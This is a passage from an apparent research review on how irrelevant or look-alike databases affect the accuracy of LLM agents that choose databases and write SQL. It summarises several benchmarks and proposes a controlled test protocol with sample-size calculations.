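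The last column falls so quickly because the chances multiply. If a search finds each needed database with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all m of them with probability pᵐ. For p = 0.8, that is 41% with four databases and 33% with five, close to the observed 40.8%. A search engine with good recall@k on single-target questions can therefore be inadequate for questions that need five databases. An agent may do better, though, because it can search again in different words.

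### One look or many

*DSABench* has four main scores. Three of them judge whole tasks, each more strictly than the one before:

- **RA-Set** is the share of tasks for which the agent selects exactly the needed databases.
- **RA-Graph** also requires the right structure, meaning the correct label for the type of task and, in sequential tasks, the correct direction in which results pass between databases.
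- **Route+Exec-Graph** also requires a correct query result from every needed database. It is the benchmark's measure of complete success, although nobody grades the final written answer.

The fourth, EA-Micro, is the share of all the needed queries that return the correct result, so it gives credit for partly finished tasks.

Luo, Wu and Xu tested several ways of choosing databases, with seven models. LLM Direct, Rerank and Constrained LLM follow a fixed schedule. LLM Direct runs a search, inspects up to three databases and has the model decide. Rerank does the same with up to ten. Constrained LLM inspects the candidates in list order until its budget runs out. The other two methods are agents that choose what to look at next, for up to 30 turns. One is a plain ReAct agent, and the other, Hermes, is instructed to split the request into separate needs, find the smallest set of databases that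 covers them, and cite evidence for each. The table gives RA-Set for three of the methods and the share of tasks for which the ReAct agent submitted a valid plan.

| Model | LLM Direct | ReAct | Hermes | Valid plans with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.1% | 39.5% | 60.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.7% | 49.8% | 60.6% | 96.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.8% | 52.2% | 55.8% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.4% | 42.0% | 50.1% | 83.1% |
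| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.3% | 29.8% | 52.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.8% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 18.0% | 37.2% | 47.5% | 89.2% |

The step-by-step methods scored higher than the others with every model. The highest RA-Set was 60.55%, from GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes, and the highest RA-Graph was 34.66%, from Claude Opus 5 with Hermes. The methods with a fixed schedule scored between 16% and 24%, and inspecting up to ten databases instead of three changed the result by less than one percentage point. Inspecting more databases evidently doesn't help much if the model can't follow up on the results.

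Hermes outperforms ReAct partly because it submits valid plans more often. With Claude Opus 5, the ReAct agent failed to submit a valid plan for almost a third of the tasks, and each failure counts as wrong. Hermes nearly always submitted one, perhaps because its schedule reserves turns for correcting a rejected plan. Among valid plans only, the two methods chose the right databases about equally often with Claude (58% and 60%), Kimi K3 (58% and 56%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (51% and 50%), while Hermes stayed ahead with the other four models. This comparison is imperfect because the valid plans may come from easier tasks. LLM Direct is far behind whether or not invalid plans are counted, and chose the right databases in only 27% to 35% of its valid plans.

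These methods also use different amounts of computation, and Luo, Wu and Xu call the comparison descriptive. An agent with 30 turns is likely to do better than one with a single look.

### From the right databases to the right results

A second experiment added SQL writing. In the set-up that *DSABench* describes in most detail, Hermes chose the databases and wrote a separate request for each, and a text-to-SQL method suited to each dataset wrote the queries. The breakdown of where tasks dropped out with Claude Opus 5 includes a half task because each interactive task counts as two halves, one for each meaning.

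| Stage | Tasks remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 815 | |
| Right databases | 482.5 | 59% |
| Right structure as well | 282 | 58% |
| Every query correct as well | 94 | 33% |

In this relatively good set-up, Claude completed 11.5% of the tasks, and the other three models tested completed 85 to 87 tasks each. Across twelve combinations of methods, without any clarification from the user, the models' median rates of complete success ranged from 6.69% to 7.98%.

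The loss at the structure stage is less serious than it looks. On the 710 non-interactive tasks, Claude got the right databases for 471 and the right structure for 282, a loss of 189. Only 22 tasks in the benchmark test whether the agent passes a value from one database to another, so at least 167 of the 189 losses must come from other tasks, where the agent chose the wrong label or invented a dependency. If it labels an exploratory task "parallel", the task counts as failed, even though the right queries may be the same. Luo, Wu and Xu say they can't separate wrong labels from wrong dependencies in their results.

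Scores would still be low without the structure requirement. The results by dataset imply that, in this set-up, every needed query was correct for only 14% to 17% of tasks, regardless of the label.

That rate is low partly because a task needs about three queries and all of them have to be right. If the queries succeed independently, 69% accuracy per query gives complete success on only about a third of tasks, since 0.69³ ≈ 0.33. This is the two-stage formula from the previous section with both factors cubed.

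Results also depend on the request that the SQL step receives. When Luo, Wu and Xu passed the user's whole request to every database, only 7.9% to 12.4% of the needed queries were correct, averaged over several set-ups. The whole request about the hockey players, for example, contains two questions, and `hockey` should answer only the second. When the agent instead wrote a separate request for each database, 16.2% to 22.4% of the queries were correct. The share of tasks completed in full rose only slightly, from 6.7–7.5% to 6.9–9.7%, because a task still fails if one error remains.

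The models had little trouble putting queries in the right order. On sequential tasks with the right databases selected, their plans were correct 87.5% to 100% of the time. Supplying the correct order did not raise complete success, which stayed between 4% and 9%. With about 20 tasks per model, this is only a rough indication.

### Asking the user which database they mean

Some questions can't be routed correctly by searching alone because they leave out a detail that determines which database to use. In one interactive task, the user asks how many courses "the department" offers. The answer is in `college_2` if they mean Physics and in `college_1` if they mean Computer Info. Systems.

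Luo, Wu and Xu ran the 105 interactive tasks both with and without letting the agent ask one question. The agent must decide whether to ask, and what to ask, before it learns which meaning applies. If the question addresses the right ambiguity, a simulated user replies and the agent can revise its choice. Each task runs once for each meaning.

| Model | Right database, no question | Right database, one question allowed |
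|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.8% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.8% | 58.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.4% | 58.3% |

Asking raised scores by about 40 points, one of the largest effects of any measure against confusion between databases. It did more than help agents choose between the two possible databases. An agent that always chose one of the two would be right half the time without asking, so scores below 20% mean that agents mostly chose both, neither or something else. After asking, they switched from a wrong choice to the right one in 43% to 46% of cases and from right to wrong in about 2%.

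Even with the reply, about 40% of the choices were wrong. "Physics" is a value stored in one of the databases, not a database name, and the agent has to work out which database contains it without being able to run a query. An agent with access to the rows might do better.

The simulated user is also more helpful than a real one. The benchmark allows exactly two meanings, treats them as equally likely, and has a prepared answer for each. A language model judges whether the agent's question is close enough to receive that answer. A real user may not know that two databases exist, or may give an equally vague reply. The agents asked for clarification in 95% to 100% of these tasks, but all of them are ambiguous, so the figure doesn't show whether an agent can tell when a question is worth interrupting the user for.

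Letting agents ask questions raised median complete success on the full benchmark to between 11.44% and 13.25%, with a best result of 16.99%. Almost all of that gain comes from the interactive tasks, which make up 12.9% of the benchmark. Complete success on them rose from zero to between 36% and 38%, which adds just under five points to the total. The zero is partly an artefact of the scoring, because complete success requires the agent to label the task "interactive", and agents that don't ask rarely do so. Without asking, agents still got the SQL right on 7% to 9% of these tasks. The improvement in choosing the right database is better evidence that asking helps, because it doesn't depend on the label.

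### How much of this is distraction?

*DSABench* doesn't compare scores with and without the irrelevant databases, so its results don't show how much those databases hurt. Luo, Wu and Xu also don't break the results down by catalogue size. The search engine's top ten contained every needed database for 81.9% of BIRD tasks but only 44.5% of Spider tasks. Spider's catalogues can be twice as large, but its tasks also differ from BIRD's, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

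The irrelevant databases are good distractors, since the benchmark's design calls for ones that look plausible from their descriptions. Agents nevertheless left out needed databases more often than they added unneeded ones. Claude Opus 5 with Hermes missed 20% of the needed databases on average, while 14% of those it selected were unneeded. Interactive tasks should account for about six of those 14 points, and some error on them is unavoidable because, without a reply from the user, any guess is wrong for at least one of the two meanings. On the remaining tasks, then, no more than about 9% of Claude's selections were unneeded. That's not bad for a strong agent with a catalogue of 66 databases, and it suggests that when a question needs several databases, overlooking one is a bigger problem than selecting an irrelevant one.

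The low scores also reflect some badly worded tasks. Luo, Wu and Xu wrote the SQL first and had a language model turn it into a request, and the requests sometimes omit conditions that the reference SQL applies. In one exploratory task, the reference answer includes only users eligible for a trial and only five of the film titles from before 2000. The user's request mentions neither restriction, so an agent could get the answer right only by luck. Three reviewers checked the candidate tasks, and an adjudicator deleted 176 of the 991 that reached the last stage, but there is no estimate of how many such mismatches remain.

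The wording of other tasks can reveal their type. Of the 291 exploratory requests, 99 contain the same stock phrase about identifying registered data sources, and 83% contain some wording of this kind, which real users don't use. An agent could learn to recognise the type of task from the phrase, which would help it get the label right.

### Real questions over pooled government data

In *TACO*, Deng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead collected 1,500 real questions from a Beijing city data service that pools databases from 31 government departments. People had asked these questions online, by phone or at service centres. About a fifth need more than one database, and 88% don't mention any table or database. Because this data is private, the team also generated 13,000 questions over 52 public databases from the open data portals of Beijing and the US government. These databases contain 13,004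 tables in total.

They gave each model the raw question and the full collection of schemas, with no step for finding the relevant tables first. Accuracy was between about 5% and 15%. The best model was OpenAI's o1, with 14.2% on the Beijing portal's data and 15.3% on the American data. The models are old by now, and most of the methods tested write the SQL without exploring the databases, so these scores say little about a current agent. The differences between conditions are more useful. For o1 on the Beijing portal, they were:

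| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| raw question, all schemas | 14.2% |
| rewritten question, all schemas | 18.6% |
| raw question, only the needed tables | 29.2% |
| rewritten question, five retrieved tables | 32.7% |
| the same, plus a step-by-step plan | 34.9% |

Giving the models only the needed tables instead of the whole collection doubled the score. Distraction doesn't explain all of that gain, because Deng and colleagues mention that some schemas were too long for the models' context windows and were cut off. They also found that o1 got over 25% of questions right with up to 25 tables and under 10% with more than 50. Cut-off schemas may also have contributed to that drop, and the questions in the two groups differ.

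Even when given exactly the right tables (third row), o1 still got 71% of the questions wrong. The plan in the last row mostly helped with questions that span several databases, where it raised accuracy from 10.7% to 16.1%.

Some of the generated questions are dubious. Reviewers judged 80.5% of a sample of 240 to be correct as they stood, and another 14% to need minor fixes. One example in the paper joins school districts in Washington State to neighbourhoods in Chicago by name, with the stated aim of seeing whether public health affects grades. Deng and colleagues could not test OpenAI's models on the real Beijing questions because of privacy rules. The best result on those questions was 28.2%, from a smaller model trained on SQL, with the full set of aids.

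### Several databases and no catalogue

Agents can also fail on questions that need several databases when they don't have to find those databases in a catalogue. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark to test this, with 104 questions over 17 datasets. Each question needs at least two databases, often in different database systems. The agent gets access only to the databases of one dataset and a description of them, so there are no distractor databases from other subjects.

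The difficulty is combining the data. Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building such agents, then damaged clean public data to resemble what the companies described. In a dataset of book reviews, for instance, a book is `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in the other, so an ordinary join finds no matches. A book's language no longer has its own column and appears only in free text.

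The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 48%. The best agent answered 70% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts. The scoring is somewhat lenient, because an answer passes if it contains the correct result, even if it also includes incorrect information.

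In these runs the agents also received hints about how the data had been damaged. Without the hints, GPT-5.5 scored 58%, the highest figure that Ma and colleagues report for the full 104 questions. That score is probably out of date as a measure of agents' ability. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) tests an agent based on the newer Claude Opus 5, but on an earlier version of the benchmark with 54 questions. The leaderboard at EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* was also set up for those 54 questions, which cover 12 datasets, so its scores aren't comparable with the 58%.

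Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, such as a text pattern that extracts part of a book's ISBN as its year of publication, 31% to a plan that could not have worked, and 11% to using the wrong data. A human reviewer agreed fully with GPT-5 on 20 of 30 cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. A second model put the causes in much the same order, with wrong data again well behind the other two.

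The 11% is evidence that agents rarely pick the wrong table or column when every database they are given is relevant. It doesn't measure how well they ignore irrelevant databases, since there were none. The agents also needed little help with this. When Ma and colleagues removed the hints and all descriptions of the databases, accuracy fell by no more than five points, and the agents made three to nine more tool calls per question to work out the structure themselves.

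The three agents correctly answered 80% to 84% of the questions on the stock market data, which has 2,754 tables. Having thousands of tables did little harm to agents that could look up the ones they wanted. No agent correctly answered any question on the patent data, which has only two tables, mainly because the dates in one column are written in too many different ways for the agents' text patterns to catch. These results come from only five stock market questions and three patent questions.

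## How should a distractor test be built and controlled?

A sound distractor test runs an agent on the same tasks with and without extra databases, makes sure the extra databases can't be used to answer the questions, and records which databases the agent queries. None of the experiments described so far does all of this, mostly because their designers wanted to measure something else. The table compares how the main experiments supply the irrelevant material.

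| Study | Source of distractors | Number | Measure of similarity | Do they hold data? | How the system reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | other SQLite databases, probably from the same benchmark | 1, 2 or 5 | database names, judged by language models | yes | probably as files the agent can open |
| Jehle and colleagues | four other real databases and up to 18 invented ones | 4 to 22 | none | only the real ones | four commands, or every schema in the prompt |
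| *LinkAlign* (AmbiDB) | Spider databases with added tables | the pooled collection | shared subject and partly shared schema | not used | embedding search over schemas |
| Sudarshan and colleagues | all other databases in Spider or BIRD | 205 or 79 | schema embeddings, for analysis only | not used, apart from some value descriptions | a ranking, with no agent |
| *DSABench* | other databases from the same dataset | catalogues of 11 to 166 | plausibility, judging by the descriptions | yes, but agents can't query it while choosing | search and inspection tools |
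| Mandal and colleagues | all other databases in the pool | 139 in the main Spider test | groups made by hand | not used | a ranking, with no agent |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random tables from other databases | enough to fill 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | none | three sample rows per table | everything in the prompt |
| Chung and colleagues | every other database in the test set | about 68 tables on BIRD | none | not used | everything in the prompt |
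| Tian and colleagues | altered copies of the needed tables | 637 tables in all | copied from the target | yes | a ranking, or a search agent |

Only Tu and colleagues varied both the number and the similarity of distractors for an agent that writes SQL, so their experiment is the natural starting point for a better one. Most of the controls below would fix a specific weakness in it.

### Distractors that can answer the question

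If a distractor can validly answer the question, the test will count a reasonable answer as an error. Sudarshan and colleagues estimate how often this happens when researchers pool existing databases. Their best method failed to rank the target database first for about a fifth of queries. Some of these failures were ambiguous queries, which the first-ranked database could also answer. They made up 9% of all queries on Spider-Route and 5% on BIRD-Route.

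For example, the annotators wrote "How many customers in state of CA?" for `store_1`, but the method chose `loan_1` and ranked `store_1` third. Both databases record customers and their states, and nothing in the question points to `store_1`.

The 9% and 5% are rough figures. Sudarshan and colleagues' recall scores imply that the target was on the shortlist but not ranked first for only about 7% and 4% of queries, and the researchers don't describe any independent check of which queries were ambiguous. But their count leaves out ambiguous queries that the method happened to get right, such as "How many books are there?", which three databases can answer. Even 4% would be a serious problem for a test meant to detect a drop of a few points, since ambiguous questions alone could cause a drop of that size.

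The stored data doesn't always show which database a question is about. If `loan_1` had no Californian customers, an agent that checked would have some reason to prefer `store_1`. But zero would still be a correct count of the Californians in `loan_1`. So a distractor could still give a valid answer even if the reference query finds no matching rows in it.

There are three ways to deal with this, and each has a cost.

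Screening removes any distractor that can answer the question. A quick check is to run the reference query on the distractor, which would catch `college_library` but miss a database that stores the same facts under other names. A better check is to have a strong model try to answer the question from the distractor alone, allow it to say that the question can't be answered, and have a person review every query it writes.

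*DSABench* used human reviewers from the start. They first saw only the request and the public descriptions of the databases, and recorded which databases seemed necessary and whether any other set would do. They saw the reference answer only afterward, because someone who already knows the target will easily find reasons why it fits best. This took 2,100 reviews for 1,356 candidate tasks. The bigger drawback of screening is that it tends to remove the closest look-alikes, since those are the databases most likely to have an answer. The test then underestimates the harm distractors cause in a company that keeps several near-copies of a database.

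Rewording keeps the look-alike and adds the missing detail to the question, for example by asking about "the store's customers". But the new words may match the database's name, which turns the choice into word matching. They may also change what the reference query should return. *DSABench* allowed changes to the wording only and discarded a task if rewording would have changed its meaning. Its adjudicator reworded 53 tasks and deleted 176, so rewording saved fewer than a quarter of the tasks that needed action. The run with the target alone must also use the new wording, because a clearer question may be easier even without distractors.

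The third option is to accept several answers by writing a reference query for each database that can answer the question and giving the agent credit for matching any of them. Each extra reference takes more work and can be wrong. Extra references also give the agent more ways to be right when distractors are present than when they are absent, which can hide a real drop in accuracy. And few users would be equally happy with any of the accepted answers. For example, someone who asks about a store's customers doesn't want a count of borrowers. It seems better to give credit only for the intended answer and to report separately how many of the answers marked wrong were valid answers from another database. When the question is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user, so the test needs to allow clarifying questions.

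### Changing only the databases

Every condition should use the same tasks, because questions can differ in difficulty by more than the effect of the distractors. The prompt must stay the same too. If it withholds the target database's name when distractors are present, it must also withhold the name when the target is the only database. Otherwise, the measured loss will include the effect of losing the name.

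*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* shows how badly this kind of mistake can distort the result of an ablation, which measures how much worse a system does when a part is removed. As in the run described earlier, the agent saw the real table and column names only in the output of its SQL translator. Removing the translator lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on 197 BigQuery tasks from 64.8% to 58.2%. That drop wasn't statistically significant, so the translator looked unimportant.

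A follow-up test replaced the tool with a lookup that returned the same names but wrote no SQL, and the success rate rose to 83.1%. Seeing the names raised the success rate by 24.9 points, while using the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3 points. The plain ablation showed only the difference between these two effects.

The same warning applies to tests of what protects agents from distractors. If a designer removes a tool for searching the catalogue and accuracy falls, the cause could be the loss of the search function or the loss of the descriptions in the search results. Giving the agent those descriptions in a plain list would separate the two effects. Adding a database can also add useful information, for instance if the documentation of a near-copy explains a column that the target's documentation doesn't. A similar distractor could then improve the agent's SQL while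 making its choice of database worse.

The right way to control prompt length depends on how the agent gets the schemas. If they are all in the prompt, the random and similar distractors should take up about the same number of tokens. The designer can do this by pairing each similar database with an unrelated one of the same size. Adding a condition with an equal amount of irrelevant non-schema text would show how much of the loss comes from length alone. If the agent fetches schemas itself, the amount it reads depends partly on whether it opens the wrong database. The designer should record that amount rather than equalize it, because equalizing it would remove part of the effect being measured.

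The order in which databases are listed can bias the results. File listings are usually alphabetical, so `Brazilian_E_Commerce` appears before `E_commerce`. An agent that always opens the first plausible file will choose wrongly when `E_commerce` is the target and correctly when `Brazilian_E_Commerce` is. The designer can give the files neutral codes and rotate the target through the list. With five distractors, the target should appear in each of the six positions equally often in every condition.

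An equal step budget can still affect the conditions unequally. In the ablation study, every agent could make 20 tool calls per task. On the 135 SQLite tasks, the smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, used all 20 on about 14 tasks per run when it had the translator, but on fewer than five when it had one of the lookups. Distractors will probably also make agents run out of calls more often, because searching uses some of them. Running out is a real failure if the deployed system has the same limit; otherwise it is an artefact of the test. The limit should be high enough that agents rarely reach it with the target alone, and the results should include how often they reach it in each condition.

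Limits on individual queries need the same care. *HybridResearcher* stops each query after 120 seconds and returns at most 500 rows, while the official evaluator for Spider 2.0-lite sets no time limit for SQLite.

### Similar names and similar contents

Tu and colleagues selected distractors by name, so their result can't show whether the agents were misled by the names or by what the databases contained. A designer can separate the two by varying them independently:

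| | Similar contents | Unrelated contents |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | a near-copy with a related name | an unrelated database with a misleading name |
| Neutral name | a near-copy under a code | an ordinary random distractor |

If an unrelated database with a misleading name does as much harm as a near-copy, the agent is choosing by name without checking the contents. If the near-copy does just as much harm when a code replaces its name, names have little effect.

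Table and column names can strongly affect results. When the ablation study replaced them with codes such as `t_8e107` in its SQLite databases, Gemini's success rate without the translator or any substitute for it fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. With the lookup, the rate barely changed (88.4% and 87.4%). Gemini had evidently been guessing most of the real names from the descriptions it was given or from memory.

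Anyone who renames databases for a distractor test also has to update the documentation and sample queries, then check that the reference queries still return their original results. In the researchers' first version, 213 of 2,312 descriptions still contained old names. The success rate of the agent with the translator fell by 10.9 points, and about half of that drop came from the agent writing SQL with names that no longer existed. The second version corrected the descriptions but also changed some ordinary English words that matched old table names.

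### Recording what the agent did

The log should record which database each query ran against, including the first database the agent opened and the one that produced the submitted answer. The designer can then directly calculate the two quantities in the earlier formula: r, the share of runs that end in the right database, and c, the share of those runs with a correct answer. The designer can also identify correct answers that came from the wrong database by luck.

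It should also include technical failures. In the ablation study, Qwen3.5-27B often left out the final bracket of a tool call when the call contained a long SQL query. The software rejected the call, and the model repeated it until it ran out of calls. The two lookup conditions lost between 22 and 51 tasks per run this way, which made the translator appear to be the better tool. When the researchers made the software accept such calls, the order reversed. A distractor test could go wrong in the same way if extra databases led to longer file paths or queries.

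### How many tasks are enough?

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* repeated the same condition with Gemini on the 135 SQLite tasks, and the success rates differed by at most 2.2 points. Yet 19–20% of tasks changed outcome between any two runs, and 30% gave mixed results over three runs. The success rate stayed stable because most of these changes cancel out. For example, if 15 tasks go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, 27 tasks (20%) have changed, but the score has moved by only three tasks, or 2.2 points.

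Chance can produce differences larger than the 2.2 points. If each of the 27 changes is equally likely to go either way, the typical difference between two runs is √27 ≈ 5.2 tasks, or 3.8 points. On the BigQuery tasks, where a similar share of outcomes changed, differences reached 6.1 points.

There is also uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For an accuracy of p measured on n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

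√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 135 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, that is about 4.3 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions helps, because a task that is hard in both no longer adds to the uncertainty. What matters then is d, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the conditions. The number of tasks needed to detect a drop of size δ is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / δ².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. If 20% of paired outcomes differ, the formula gives:

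| Drop to detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 1,740 |
| 5 points | about 630 |
| 10 points | about 160 |

With one run per condition, 135 tasks are enough to detect a drop of about 11 points, but the chance of detecting a 3-point drop is only about 12%.

These numbers assume that each task runs once per condition and that tasks are independent. The 20% figure comes from repeated runs of one model under the same condition. Distractors that actually change some outcomes would probably increase it, and a more consistent agent would lower it.

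The weakest assumption is that task outcomes are independent. The 135 tasks cover only 30 databases, and all tasks on the same target have the same look-alikes, so an agent that confuses `Pagila` with `sqlite-sakila` may fail every `Pagila` task. The usual correction multiplies the required number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of tasks per database and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 4.5 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, detecting a 3-point drop requires about 2,350 tasks instead of 1,740. Adding databases would help more than adding questions about the same ones.

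Averaging over several runs, as Tu and colleagues did, helps more when distractors slightly lower the chance of success on nearly every task than when they cause a few tasks to fail every time. If the agent is as noisy as Gemini and the harm is spread across nearly all tasks, five runs per condition on about 350 tasks are enough to detect a 3-point drop. If the same drop comes from 3% of tasks going from always right to always wrong, five runs would require about 600 tasks. Even an unlimited number of runs would require about 250, because the result depends on how many vulnerable tasks happen to be in the sample.

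By the same reasoning, Tu and colleagues' five runs on 135 tasks could reliably detect a drop of about 5 points if the harm is spread evenly across tasks, and about 8 points if it is concentrated in tasks that fail in every run. Correlation between tasks that share a database raises both figures.

### Errors in the reference answers

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for errors and human experts verified them. The error rate for BIRD is the 52.8% given earlier, but the published rate for Spider 2.0-Snow is 62.8% (76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries), not 66.1%. The Spider rate is for the reference queries as of August 2025. The Spider team updated them that October, so the current rate may be lower.

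The most common error, found in about 58% of the faulty examples in both datasets, was misunderstanding the schema or the data. In other examples, the SQL didn't match the question, as when a query for weather near a certain place swapped longitude and latitude.

The researchers also corrected the 48 questions that had errors in a sample of 100 from BIRD, then rescored 16 open-source systems. Scores changed by anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 19-point rise. The first-place system dropped to seventh, so the benchmark's rankings are unreliable as well as its scores.

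Faulty references mostly cancel out in a paired comparison, but they make any real drop look smaller. If half the references reject every sensible answer, a real drop of 6 points looks like 3, and the test needs twice as many tasks to detect it.

However, some errors don't cancel. A look-alike distractor can make an ambiguous question unanswerable. Jin and colleagues found ambiguity in 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples.

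An error in a reference query can also favour one way of writing the query. Several BIRD references count duplicates because the annotator forgot `DISTINCT`. CHESS, a careful system, answered five such questions correctly but was marked wrong. SFT CodeS-15B, a weaker system, made the annotator's mistake on two of them and was marked correct. If distractors left an agent with fewer steps to check its work, it might make more of these mistakes, and its measured accuracy could rise.

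Testing on more than one set of data can catch wrong queries that pass by luck. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) used language models to generate a second set of data for each question and required the submitted query to match the reference on both. On the 135 SQLite tasks, this lowered GPT-5.4's score from 40.0% to between 26% and 30%, depending on which model generated the data. Some of the lost answers may have been correct, since a correct query can disagree with a faulty reference on new data. But the check is useful for a distractor test, where an answer from the wrong database could match by accident. Jin and colleagues used a simpler remedy for six of their questions, adding rows to the database so that right and wrong queries gave different results.

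### A protocol for one test

The following design would test whether a look-alike database does more harm than an unrelated one of the same size. Every condition uses five distractors, and only one of them changes between conditions.

1. Choose 640 questions, four from each of 160 Spider and BIRD databases. Have experts check the references and replace the faulty ones. The agent that Jin and colleagues used to find errors cost $0.44 per BIRD question, so a first pass would cost about $280, not counting the experts' time.
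2. Make a look-alike for each target by copying its schema, changing a few names and filling it with data from a different organisation. Make sure that an equivalent query returns a different result there.
3. Pick an unrelated database of about the same size as the look-alike, and four more unrelated databases to use alongside either one. All of them should hold data.
4. Write a one-line description of every database, and word each question so that only one description fits. Have two reviewers who don't know the target pick the databases that could answer it. Reword or drop the question if either of them picks anything else.
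5. Run each question three times in each of three conditions: the target alone, the target with the five unrelated databases, and the target with the look-alike and the other four. Use codes as file names, rotate the target's position, and keep the prompt, tools and limits identical. The prompt should never name the target.
6. Log every query and the database it ran on, along with the tokens read, any rejected tool calls and any run that reached the step limit.
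7. For each database, average the difference in accuracy between the look-alike condition and the unrelated one. If similarity made no difference, each of these 160 averages would be as likely to be positive as negative. Flip their signs at random 10,000 times and count how often the overall difference is at least as large as the real one.
8. Report r and c for each condition, and the share of wrong answers that came from the look-alike.

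This adds up to 5,760 runs per model. With noise like Gemini's and a correlation of 0.1 within databases, the test would have at least 80% power to detect a 5-point difference, even if the harm were concentrated in questions that fail every time. It would not reliably detect a 3-point difference. Artificial copies are tidier than the near-duplicates that build up in a real company, so a smaller run on natural pairs, such as `Pagila` and `sqlite-sakila`, would be a useful check.

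## What do the results say about other tool-using agents?

Tu and colleagues found that irrelevant material lowered the accuracy of SQL agents, and that similar distractors did more harm than unrelated ones. Irrelevant material also lowers accuracy in most tests outside SQL, but similar distractors do more harm in only some of them. Whether other agents show both effects seems to depend on how the distractor reaches the model and what happens when the model acts on it.

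### Distracting text in the prompt

The broadest evidence comes from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which tests the effect of extra text in the prompt. It uses 11 existing datasets covering questions about retrieved documents, hard reasoning problems, alignment (including social bias) and customer service with tools. Each task has four versions: unchanged, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", a distractor that resembles the question. A language model wrote the hard negatives from the questions, and the researchers then removed 2.7% of the data so that no distractor would help with its task.

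Every kind of distractor lowered the average score of all seven models, and hard negatives lowered it the most for each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with a chat history and to 48.0 with a hard negative. The drop with hard negatives ranged from 30% to 81% of a model's original average.

The 81% figure overstates the harm because the averages are harmonic means, n / Σ(1/xᵢ) for n scores xᵢ, which drop sharply when a single score is close to zero. The weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fell from 10.2% to 0.8% on one dataset, which pulled down its average. By an ordinary average, it lost 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 29%, which are still large drops.

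The two datasets closest to a database agent's work come from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent looks up and changes customers' records through tools. These are the average scores of the seven models:

| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 55.2% | 44.2% | 33.6% | 20.5% |
| τ-bench, airline | 47.8% | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

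The hard negatives did far more harm than the random text in the retail tasks, but all three kinds of distractor did about the same harm in the airline tasks. The hard negatives may have been more misleading in the retail tasks. Whatever the reason, results from one set of hard negatives may not carry over to another.

*Lost in the Noise* also sorts pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by embedding similarity. As similarity rises, accuracy falls and the models write more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning isn't just a response to more text. The models may keep checking whether the similar text is relevant and sometimes treat it as relevant when it isn't. But the groups mix all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar groups presumably contain mostly hard negatives, which differ from random documents in more than similarity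 because a model wrote them for the question.

Adding retrievers, calculators and a multi-step loop improved the models' performance on the unchanged tasks but reduced it on the tasks with distractors. Lee, Jo and colleagues suggest that an agent treats what its tools return as correct, and that an early mistake then affects later steps. A SQL agent could fail in the same way if it based its plan on the first plausible schema it read.

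### The retriever decides which distractors matter

In one experiment on agents' memory, similarity had the opposite effect. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MINTEVAL*, inserted one, three or five irrelevant sentences between the facts in simple stories. A typical fact is "Mary went to the kitchen", and a question might ask where Mary is now. "In-domain" distractors had the same simple form as the facts, while "out-of-domain" ones came from novels.

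Of the three systems tested, one put the whole story in the prompt, one used an embedding model to retrieve passages, and one, Mem-α, built an organised memory as it read. Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractor sentences grew. The retrieval system lost the most accuracy with sentences from novels, which it retrieved more often than in-domain ones. The source of the distractors made little difference for the other two systems.

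A rough way to think about this is

harm ≈ P(the distractor reaches the model) × P(it misleads the model once there).

When the whole story is in the prompt, every distractor reaches the model. A retriever passes on only a few passages, five in most of the *MINTEVAL* experiments, so a distractor among them can also displace the fact the question needs. Even a sentence from a novel, which may be unlikely to make the model answer that Mary is in the garden, can do harm this way.

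It is unclear why the retriever preferred the novels. Their sentences are probably longer and more varied, so some may happen to match a question. The researchers also removed the in-domain sentences that would have been most confusing, those with the same subject and object, to keep the reference answers valid. So the experiment is weak evidence that similar distractors are harmless, but good evidence that the retriever can reverse the usual order.

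This matters for database agents because the databases a test designer considers similar may not be the ones the retriever returns. Tu and colleagues chose databases with similar names. A system that searches column descriptions might never retrieve some of those databases, and might retrieve an oddly described one that no person would consider similar. A test of that system should include the databases its search ranks highly.

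### Noise in the agent's tools

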